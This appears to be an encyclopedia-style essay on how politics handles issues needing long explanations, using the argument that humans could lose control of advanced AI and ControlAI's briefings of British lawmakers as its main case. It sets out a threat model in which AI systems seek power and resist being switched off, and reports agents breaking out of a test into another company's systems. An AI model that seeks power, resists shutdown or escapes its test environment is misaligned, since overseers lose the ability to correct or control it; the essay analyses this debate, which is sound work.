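# How public debate handles issues that need a long technical explanation

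## What makes an issue need a long explanation

Most political arguments rely on ideas the audience already knows. People on both sides of an argument over a new tax, for example, know what a tax is. A smaller group of issues requires people to learn several unfamiliar technical ideas, in order, before they can agree or disagree. These include monetary policy and parts of nuclear power, genetic engineering and climate science. The main current example is the claim that people could lose control of advanced AI, meaning that they could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Some researchers think this could end in the death of all humans, a possibility known as "extinction risk", while others think the claim is speculation. They also disagree about why the public has been slow to take it up, and one answer is that it takes too long to explain.

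Inferential distance is the usual name for the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim someone is making. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), which starts with hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people who have no writing and all share the same background knowledge. Someone who finds a new oasis has to tell the others where it is, but not what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. Yudkowsky thinks people still expect to be about one step away from each other, so they go back one step in an explanation when the listener needs two or more. The listener then hears a claim with no visible support and concludes that the speaker is lying, stupid or crazy.

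Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". That persuades a physicist, who has absorbed a few centuries of science in which simple theories succeeded. To anyone else it sounds mildly interesting, and the biologist seems far too excited about it. So how much explanation is needed depends on the listener as well as the claim. Yudkowsky adds that explainers who tell an audience how much background it lacks will come across as condescending. His evolutionary account of why explainers misjudge this is a guess, offered without data, but his observation that they do misjudge it doesn't depend on that account.

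Political scientists had reached a similar idea much earlier by studying voters. In *The Two Faces of Issue Voting*, Carmines and Stimson (1980) divided issues into "hard" and "easy". An easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has long been on the political agenda. People respond to it by gut feeling. A hard issue requires voters to compare the candidates' policies and work out which would serve them better. Carmines and Stimson found that people who vote on easy issues are no more educated, informed or active than people who do not vote on issues.

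Loss of control is a hard issue by every criterion. It is technical and new to party politics, and since almost nobody is in favour of losing control of machines, the dispute is about whether it could happen and what would prevent it. But a hard issue can become easy. *"Easy Issues" in American Politics* (Cizmar, 2011), a dissertation on the theory, argues that political talk makes issues easy, within limits, and points out that Carmines and Stimson themselves granted that every issue has simple and complex sides. Its opening case is the American election of 1896, which centred on the dry question of whether to coin silver as well as gold. Indebted farmers could see that more money in circulation would raise the price of their crops, William Jennings Bryan compared the gold standard to a crucifixion, and the parties realigned around the issue. The farmers could take a side without knowing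 the quantity theory of money, but an economist's version of the question still needed as long an explanation as before.

### The loss-of-control argument in six steps

Explaining the argument to a listener with no background takes about six steps, and each requires the listener to give up something a sensible person might well believe.

1. Developers train AI systems rather than program them. The belief in the way is "someone programmed it to do that", which is true of most other software. Bourgon (2023), the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, addressed it in a written statement to the US Senate by retelling a television interview. The interviewer objects that people designed these systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method behind them, replies that people designed only the learning algorithm, which then produced networks that nobody really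 understands. An engineer who opens one up finds trillions of numbers and no line of code that states a goal.

2. Training does not guarantee the goals the developers intended. "They tested it, and it does what it's told" is the natural reply. But training rewards behaviour, and quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour until the system meets a situation that training never covered. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts this as a difference in difficulty: a system that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than one that would, but still looks attractive enough to deploy.

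3. Companies have strong reasons to build systems that pursue goals over long periods, making plans and acting on them with a working picture of the world. Against this stands the experience of a chatbot that answers a question and stops. ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes", as one parliamentary staffer told García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), an account by an adviser at the campaign group ControlAI.

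4. Power helps with almost any goal. People often assume that a machine would have to be conscious, or evil, to turn on its makers. The argument needs neither. A system that plans to finish a job can work out that it will not finish if someone shuts it down, and that money, computers and influence would all help. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident: contamination is hard to contain, but it is not trying to spread.

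5. Somebody deploys such a system anyway. "The board would stop it" is the everyday belief here. It assumes that the board can see the fault, and that it would give up a product that earns money and that competitors are also about to sell.

6. People cannot undo the mistake. "We'd just switch it off" is probably the most common reply of all, and it is a good one against a weak system. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at things like strategy, engineering and persuasion, which would expect the attempt and prepare for it. If enough of these failures add up, humanity permanently loses its power over events.

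The order of the steps matters a lot. A listener who still holds the belief at step 1 will hear step 4 as "someone programmed it to resist being switched off", and will reasonably ask why nobody arrests that person. People who are told only the last step will think it sounds like the plot of a film.

The argument is divided into six steps here only for convenience. Carlsmith's version also has six premises, but they do not match these steps. He was writing at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for readers who already knew how developers make AI, so his premises leave out step 1. He begins with the claim that powerful planning systems will become possible and affordable by 2070. He then argues that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous but appealing ones. His last three premises are that some deployed systems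 will seek power and do enormous damage (he suggests over a trillion dollars), that this will grow until it disempowers roughly everyone, and that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the same material into shorter claims with names like "situational awareness" and "power-seeking".

### What a chain does to a probability

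A conclusion that needs every step is less likely than any doubtful step on its own. To get its probability, multiply the steps together, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

A listener who gives each of six steps an 80% chance of being true ends up giving the conclusion a 26% chance. At 90% per step, the conclusion gets 53%, and at 95% it gets 74%. So someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion without contradiction. Carlsmith first estimated the chance that all six of his premises were true at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. If each premise were equally likely, 5% overall would mean about 61% per premise, and 10% would mean about 68%.

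A listener who sees a 26% chance that people will lose control of AI would presumably tell a pollster that they don't believe it will happen. What they should do about the risk is a separate question. An engineer who gave a bridge a 26% chance of collapse would close it. Sætra and Danaher (2023) point out in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that risk managers consider probability and consequence together and routinely plan for unlikely events with very large effects. Public debate tends to treat the question as one of belief, which puts arguments with many steps at a disadvantage.

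Some people who take the risk seriously distrust this arithmetic altogether. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, takes its example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. The 2% may have been a fair forecast in advance, but Silver's odds for the later stages were mistaken, because if Trump had already passed the first four, Silver had misjudged him.

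The same thing can happen with AI. A listener who supposes that steps 1 to 4 are true has to imagine a world where companies have built long-range planners that have the wrong goals and seek power. In that world, the board has presumably already missed something. If imagining this raises the listener's probability for each of the last two steps from 80% to 95%, the probability that all six steps are true rises from 26% to 37%.

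Arbital's other objection is that several routes can lead to the same outcome. Trump collected enough delegates that the sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never took place. For AI, Sætra and Danaher mention a gradual loss of control over water and electricity as societies come to depend on AI to run them. That route does not require a system that seeks power. If it has an independent 10% chance, combining it with the earlier 26% gives a chance of about a third that at least one of the two happens. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic who keeps adding stages can make nearly anything look unlikely.

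These are good objections to careless inputs, but the multiplication itself is valid. Similar arithmetic can also produce a high estimate. A worried person who lists twenty independent routes at 5% each gets a 64% chance of at least one. It also isn't clear that ordinary listeners guess too low. According to a 1974 text by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen because they anchor on the chance of a single one. If so, someone who has just agreed to six plausible steps is likely to give an estimate well above 26%. According to the same text, people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, which would lower their estimates when there are several routes. Only tests on real audiences could show which error is larger. Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, advises against the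 method entirely. Carlsmith uses it anyway, with a list of cautions and an appendix on its pitfalls, which seems better because readers can at least see where they disagree with him.

### Uncertainty, unfamiliarity and distance in time

People often call a question "too complicated" when they mean that its answer is uncertain. A long mathematical proof has hundreds of steps and no uncertainty. Whether a severe pandemic will arrive in the next ten years is very uncertain, but the question takes one sentence to state. A long chain of doubtful steps does accumulate doubt, as the multiplication above shows. But six steps that are each 99.9% certain still give 99.4% confidence in the conclusion, even though they take time to follow.

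Unfamiliarity is another reason an issue can need a long explanation. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% used AI chatbots. The argument about AI chatbots is still mostly unfamiliar, even though about half the country knows the product. Using the product may even add a step to the explanation, because someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has a definite picture of AI to unlearn.

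Distance in time is the feature most easily mistaken for length of explanation, because people put off issues with either one. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and notes that his main argument does not depend on a date. Bourgon told the Senate in 2023 that a growing number of researchers expected human-level AI within a decade, and possibly within a few years, but the explanation has the same number of steps on either timetable.

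Monetary policy and vaccination score quite differently:

| | Loss of control of AI | Raising interest rates to curb inflation | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About six steps | About four: rates, borrowing, spending, prices | Two or three, plus one for protecting other people |
| Uncertainty | High; experts dispute several steps | Moderate; economists argue mostly about size and timing | Low for long-established vaccines |
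| Unfamiliarity | Familiar product, new argument | Familiar from mortgages and shop prices | Familiar from childhood |
| Distance in time | In dispute: years or decades | Often a year or more | Usually weeks until protection |

A long explanation makes an issue harder to discuss, but length does not by itself predict who will resist the explanation. The explanation for vaccination is short, the evidence for the established vaccines is strong, and nearly everyone has encountered one, yet people still fight about vaccination. Explaining interest rates takes more steps, but hardly anybody thinks a central banker is crazy for believing the explanation.

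### The claim may be weak

When someone makes a long argument for something false, the audience looks blank or decides that the speaker is mad, which is the same reception Yudkowsky describes. So that reception cannot show that an argument is sound and just many steps away from what the audience already believes. Inferential distance is also too convenient a diagnosis, because a believer can dismiss any critic as someone who hasn't yet followed all the steps.

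Sætra and Danaher borrow from an older article on risk the distinction between two traps, failing to perceive real dangers and imagining ones that don't exist. Those who warn about extinction from AI fear the first, and their critics fear the second. Sætra and Danaher list five objections to the warnings: the risks are speculative and uncertain, and the warnings draw attention away from present harms, serve as a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, get in the way of AI's benefits, and feed hype.

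Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made the sceptical case to the same Senate forum as Bourgon. She compares fears about AI to earlier fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Before it started up, people feared that it would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had lent the idea some respectability when one paper predicted that such machines could be "black hole factories" if space has extra dimensions. The collider ran, no dangerous black hole appeared, and CERN still answers the question on its website. Omaar argues that such claims tend to accompany breakthroughs, and that halting the research would have been a mistake. She also contrasts AI safety with climate change. Scientists understand the mechanisms of warming well, but research on AI safety is still young,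 so a panel of experts might produce only a brittle consensus.

The collider comparison is a useful warning about a type of claim, but it is less convincing as an answer to the claim about AI. Physicists could check the black-hole fear against nature, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Nobody has a similar record for machines that plan better than people, though sceptics can reply that this missing record is their complaint. Omaar herself does not dismiss the risk. She says policymakers cannot know which experts are right, and proposes an institute to watch for signs of human-level AI.

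Better evidence for the sceptics, I would say in their place, is who some of them are.

 

Timnit Gebru and Deb Raji have spent their careers on AI and already know that developers train these systems. Sætra and Danaher list both among the experts who attacked the 2023 public statements on AI risk, and quote the AI researcher Joanna Bryson calling existential risk a "fantasy". Inferential distance cannot easily explain these experts' objections. But many of them object to the motives behind the warnings, or to the attention the warnings take from bias and privacy, and a person could accept all six steps and share both complaints. Hinton knows the technology equally well and is worried, so knowing how AI works evidently does not determine whether someone worries about existential risk.

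Listeners may also be right to reject the short version of an argument, even if the long one is better. Bourgon's statement relies on Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and on the example of species that humans have wiped out. Carlsmith discusses the same kind of comparison, with chimpanzees, and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can also shape the thing that might replace them. A senator could understand the short argument and still reject it for these reasons.

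Researchers could partly test whether people reject the argument because it is long or because it is weak by asking them to restate it before asking whether they believe it. If length is the obstacle, people who can restate the argument accurately should accept it far more often than those who cannot. If the argument is weak, people who restate it accurately should still reject it, and should tend to object to the same step. The step also helps explain the disagreement, because someone who rejects step 1 has a fact wrong about how developers make AI, whereas someone who rejects step 4 or step 6 may be making a judgement that many specialists share.

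A fair test of whether people doubt an argument because it is long or because it is weak must give sceptics equal time and equal skill, since a skilled explainer can persuade people of all sorts of things. If belief rises after the full case but falls back after the reply, the argument had a flaw that the short version didn't reveal. If most of the rise remains, length was probably a large part of the problem. Events can also shorten the explanation people need. Once news coverage has made it common knowledge that AI systems pursue goals over long periods, more people should believe the conclusion if length was the obstacle. If the argument is weak, people should accept step 3 but still doubt the steps after it.

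## How much time news, parliaments and briefings allow

At an ordinary 150 words a minute, the six steps of the loss-of-control argument take three or four minutes to say. That assumes no elaboration or interruptions, and a listener who gets stuck on step 2 will need longer. A friend will usually listen for four minutes, but television news and legislatures mostly don't allow a speaker that long, so people who want to make the argument have looked for places that do.

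### News, hearings and podcasts

The best-known measurements come from American election coverage. In *Sound Bite News* (1992), the communication scholar Daniel Hallin reported that the average sound bite on the network evening news, meaning a stretch in which viewers heard somebody speak, fell from 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988. Kiku Adatto found that about a fifth of presidential candidates' sound bites lasted a minute or more in 1968, and that none did in 1988. *Taking Television Seriously* (2007), by Erik Bucy and Maria Elizabeth Grabe, found that by 2004 the candidates' average was under eight seconds, and the networks spent more time showing candidates without their voices than showing them talking.

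Hallin thought the news of 1968 was worse in some ways, since long clips could be dull. By 1988, reporters were using short clips as material for stories they narrated themselves, so they gained much of the time cut from clips. Reporters who know how developers train AI can use that time to explain it. The figures stop in 2004, and many viewers have since switched from the evening news to their phones.

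Congressional hearings allow slightly more time. In US House committees, each member usually has five minutes to question a witness, including the witness's answers. If a member takes a minute to set up the question, the witness has four minutes left, enough to go through the six steps once before the next member asks about something else. A committee can agree to let some members or staff ask questions for longer, up to an hour shared equally between the parties. In the British House of Commons, a backbencher seeking to introduce a bill under the Ten Minute Rule can speak for up to ten minutes, and one opponent can reply for up to ten minutes.

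Podcasts allow far more time. In spring 2023 Yudkowsky talked to Lex Fridman for more than three hours and to Dwarkesh Patel for about four. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated, talked to Fridman for more than two and a half hours the following year.

| Setting | Time | Words at 150 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Network news sound bite, 1968 | 43 seconds | About 110 |
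| Network news sound bite, 1988 | 9 seconds | About 20 |
| One member's turn in a US House committee, answers included | 5 minutes | 750 |
| Ten Minute Rule speech in the House of Commons | 10 minutes | 1,500 |
| Private briefing by the campaign group ControlAI | 45 minutes | About 6,750 |
| Long podcast | 3 to 4 hours | 27,000 to 36,000 |

Public debate does have room for long arguments. Anyone with a free afternoon can hear the case for and against at a length that no broadcaster in 1968 would have considered. But the people who listen to four hours on AI are mostly those who were already interested in it, and everyone else sees a clip at most.

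### Why there isn't room for every problem

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave a general account of this shortage in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They use the term "public arenas" for the places where people raise and argue about problems, such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, films and charities. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many pages and reporters, a committee has only so many hearing days, and a reader can worry about only so much beyond their own concerns. There are always far more problems than the arenas can take up. Which ones get in depends on factors such as drama, novelty and the interests of powerful groups, and Hilgartner and Bosk argue that the harm a problem does is a poor guide to the attention it receives.

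They describe how problems compete with one another, and how people compete over the definition of each problem. Both kinds of competition were present when a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI in April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that members elsewhere in Congress were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and money for the Department of Homeland Security. Those at the roundtable raised different problems with AI. One member worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, and another about AI pornography that uses real people's likenesses. Others brought up models that might refuse to let American forces kill, and the energy that AI consumes. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, raised the risk of extinction, asking whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction".

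Sætra and Danaher list the objection that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. This objection depends on something like Hilgartner and Bosk's theory, in which public attention is limited. But limited attention doesn't always hurt issues that need a long explanation. Human extinction is more dramatic than procurement rules for chatbots, and dramatic problems attract attention more easily. Hilgartner and Bosk also think that attention in one arena increases attention in others, so a problem that does well in the press has a better chance in a legislature. Their theory is less helpful for judging any single failure, because a problem that nobody takes up may have lost out to competing problems or may never have deserved attention.

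### Why a dismissal takes less time than the answer

Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank where Omaar made her case against alarm, was one of the panellists who answered Crane. He said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," which takes about three seconds to say. He went on to say that the government should seriously fund safety research, so he was not dismissing the concern. But a panellist who disagreed with his first sentence would have needed several minutes to explain why.

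The difference comes from what the audience already believes. "We'd just switch it off" takes two seconds to say because it relies on everyone's experience of machines. Answering it means going back through steps 3, 4 and 6, on why such a system would resist and might succeed, which takes at least a minute. In that time the first speaker can add "the board would stop it" and "it's only a chatbot", which each need their own answer. An audience with no background will think the first speaker sounds sensible and the person answering sounds evasive.

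Programmers have an adage, coined by Alberto Brandolini in 2013, that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. To apply it, people must already know which side is talking nonsense. "AI will kill everyone" also takes two seconds to say, and a sceptic who accepts that developers train these systems but rejects step 4 needs several minutes to explain why. Hinton's remark about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones is much shorter than Carlsmith's reply about chimpanzees and mice. Likewise, Omaar's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider is shorter than the answer about cosmic rays. Short formats help whoever can rely on what the audience already thinks. On an unfamiliar question that is usually the doubter, but this may change once the warning is familiar too.

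### ControlAI's briefings, step by step

People who can't get four minutes to speak in public can ask for more time in private. The fullest record of this approach on AI risk comes from ControlAI, where García Martínez leads the work with British parliamentarians. The group wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its founder, Miotti (2026), describes the method as meeting everyone relevant in the democratic process, telling them about the risk and asking them to act, "systematically and repeatedly".

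ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first approached members known to be interested in AI, which was slow, and then started emailing lawmakers cold. More agreed to meet than expected. García Martínez kept writing to members who had ignored two emails, because they may only have had full inboxes, and reports that nobody got angry and a few people said thank you. When the advisers remembered, they ended each meeting by asking for the name of a colleague.

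The lawmakers they reached had very little staff help with a subject like this. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of ChatGPT for tasks like drafting a speech.

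The briefing lasts 45 minutes and is usually given by two advisers. They show the lawmaker the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of famous signatories, and explain that AI is "grown, not built". The rest depends on the lawmaker, who can ask what García Martínez calls "silly questions". These help the advisers find out which everyday belief is in the way of understanding the issue, which can't be done in a sound bite. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a 2026 follow-up, García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. Some meeting time is also lost to other things. One short meeting started late, and the MP then left for about five minutes to queue for coffee.

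Next the advisers ask the lawmaker to sign a short statement. Signatories say that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say specialised AI is good for growth and public services, but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. When García Martínez and colleagues first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they were told that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

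Signatories are supposed to go on to make public statements and then act in Parliament. In December 2025, MPs used debates and op-eds to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and asked about extinction risk in committee. In January 2026, the subject came up in two House of Lords debates, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. On 18 March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency reasonably likely to cause, for example, large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

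Support grew like this:

| Date | Briefings | Supporters in the UK | Share who signed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | | 1 in 3 | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 126 parliamentarians, plus 14 meetings with staff only | Over 100 | | García Martínez |
| March 2026 | | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 | Miotti |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% | lgonza |

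The last row comes from the most detailed assessment of the campaign, which lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. The 48.5% covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. It excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting began. Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings would give 78%, but that would count people who signed without being briefed.

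Of the 125, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers, from a staff of 9 to 15, did the work. ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to their representatives, which British subscribers had used to send more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten of the signatures to those emails.

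### From signatures to a bill

The campaign moved much faster in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems that summer. On 8 September Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in the UK. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

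ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence by what it could do, as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the human authorities. This definition saves a lot of explaining, because an MP can support a ban on anything that could overpower the government without having a view on how developers would build it. An MP who thinks no such system is possible can call the bill pointless just as quickly.

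The bill probably won't become law. Private members' bills rarely do, and this one lacks government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Parliament set its second reading for 13 November.

The proposed emergency shutdown power fared no better at first. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment to the cyber security bill that would create what he called an "emergency kill switch". The government rejected it on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

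On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a modest way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) discusses what appears to be the same clause and thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

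AI then got more time. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured a debate for 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes it as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had become prominent since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

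ControlAI's briefings probably did not cause the sudden rise in attention, because it had its 125 signatures before July and, by the prime minister's account, the rise came afterwards. But the briefings ensured that when attention rose, Parliament already had an MP with a bill to introduce and dozens of colleagues who had heard the case for it. Most campaigns don't achieve that much, although it is less than persuading a country.

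### How much the signing rate can tell us

The 48.5% covers only lawmakers who had agreed to a briefing. A lawmaker who gives 45 minutes to a group that warns about extinction is probably more curious or worried about AI than one who ignores its email. After about seventeen months, the campaign had signatures from roughly 47 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The other 93% included MPs who had never been briefed, MPs who had been briefed and declined to sign, and ministers, who generally can't sign a statement that presses their own government.

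There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many of the lawmakers who got a 45-minute briefing would have signed after a good email. If 48.5% of the 160 meetings led to a signature, that accounts for about 78 of the 125 supporters, and the other 47 or so must have signed without a briefing. This estimate is rough because a few meetings were with staff or were repeat visits, but it suggests that many lawmakers will sign this statement without a 45-minute explanation.

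ControlAI could find this out fairly cheaply. It has many more lawmakers to approach than advisers to send, so it could choose at random whom to invite first. A few months later, it could compare everyone it had invited, including those who refused, with those it had not yet invited.

A signature is also weak evidence of what the lawmaker understood. García Martínez treats it as a sign that lawmakers grasp the issue and care about it. It is certainly better evidence than a compliment, because parliamentarians are polite to nearly all their visitors. But the first part of the statement only reports what famous people have said about extinction, so it is true even if they are wrong. The last part is a request that the government keep its own promise. A member could agree with both parts and still believe that someone programmed ChatGPT line by line. The claim about national security commits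 them to more, but they could accept it without knowing why a system might seek power.

García Martínez's own account gives another reason to be careful. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. Once there were around 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and members found it easier to join after people they trusted had done so. The signing rate rose from a third to about a half over the same period. The explanation may have improved with practice, but lawmakers may instead have used the longer list of colleagues' names as a cue, a signal that people rely on in place of working through the argument. To help distinguish between these explanations, an adviser could call signatories a month later and ask why anyone would expect an AI system to resist being switched off.

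The outside assessment of ControlAI is only partly independent. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They took much of their data from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and concluded that it deserves more funding. To their credit, they disclose all this, but their comparisons are still worth checking.

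lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and call it one of the fastest and most resource-efficient they found. Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign, took five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, more than twice ControlAI's monthly rate if only MPs are counted. The People's Pledge had large advantages, including a sympathetic press, a wealthy chairman and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, while ControlAI was campaigning on an issue that hardly anybody in Parliament had heard of. ControlAI's rate also depends on the starting date. lgonza and the co-author count sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would make it twenty.

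The best comparison may be Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, because it also called for a kind of law that no country had. The campaign got 412 MPs, nearly two-thirds of the House, to sign a motion supporting a binding climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the launch. The campaign had at least 120 staff and some 200,000 supporters who wrote to their MPs, and most of those supporters presumably already knew what climate change was.

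### Who else is asking for lawmakers' time

AI companies were also asking for meetings, mostly with people who had more power. In government transparency records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies. They found about one for ControlAI. The science and technology department alone accounted for 314 of the industry meetings, or about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had more meetings there (37) than all non-industry participants combined (28).

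This isn't quite a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, who don't have to disclose their meetings. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job, and nobody recorded how many of these conversations touched on losing control of AI. But while ministers are hearing about investment and data centres, nobody is explaining step 2 to them. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for just four technology companies in the United States in 2024.

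ControlAI has since taken its method abroad and reports over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, according to lgonza and a co-author, and several parliamentary hearings followed. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that by September 2026 the group had shown a draft ban to congressional offices of both parties.

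Other advocates had gone to Congress earlier. In May and June 2023, one who writes under the name Orpheus16 held some 50 to 70 meetings about AI policy with congressional staff, and García Martínez still recommends his account of them to anyone who wants to do the same. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strong federal safety law, held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, along with eight group briefings that reached more than 150 staff members, before it ran out of money and closed in 2025.

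A former member of the centre's staff has written that nobody really knows what the meetings achieved. Three offices accepted the centre's changes to their draft bills, and a few others quoted its endorsements. Its larger proposal, a licensing system for advanced AI, made no progress. The former staff member attributes the closure partly to the centre's own mistakes, such as hiring too fast, and partly to funders who prefer research to advocacy.

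The Center for AI Policy held two and a half times as many meetings as ControlAI and had much less to show for them, partly because the two groups asked for different things. The Center for AI Policy was asking for laws, and congressional aides can't sign a statement on behalf of their bosses. ControlAI asked for signatures, which a lawmaker can give in an afternoon and anyone can count. By May 2026, neither group had caused Parliament or Congress to pass a law.

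The centre's executive director guessed that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, less time than a single ControlAI briefing takes. This matches what advocates found in meetings. In early 2025, one advocate quoted by García Martínez met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read off what a language model is doing. Two months later, the same advocate met an office director who needed help explaining what a data centre is.

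An adviser who briefs ministers' aides and senior officials in Europe thinks that people who argue about how to present the risk of losing control of AI mostly overlook how few policymakers have heard the argument for it. The adviser estimates that about 2% of the policymakers they deal with have met the argument often enough to have an opinion of it, another 10% or so have heard of it mainly from people dismissing it, and the remaining 88% have never had the conversation. This is one person's impression of their own contacts, not a survey, and it can hardly describe Britain now that the prime minister talks about the risk in front of a committee. But if it is even roughly right for other countries, most policymakers there who haven't taken up the argument have not heard it, rather than rejected it as too long or too weak.

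Briefings alone would change that very slowly. García Martínez briefed between 50 and 60 MPs in her first seventeen months. At that pace she would need more than fifteen years to brief all 650, and Britain holds a general election at least every five years.

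## Why AI risk does not fit existing political categories

A lawmaker who never gets a briefing still has to decide what kind of problem AI is. That decision determines which committee handles it, which colleagues already care and which laws apply. People usually decide by comparing the new problem with an old one. When rental scooters appeared on pavements, for example, city councils treated them as a traffic problem and needed no technical explanation. People have compared the risk of losing control of AI with at least seven older problems, but every comparison leaves out part of the argument.

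### How a new issue finds a place in politics

Communication researchers call this kind of sorting framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote one view of the problem, its cause, who is in the wrong and what to do. In Entman's cold war example, American news reports presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault and support for the other side as the remedy.

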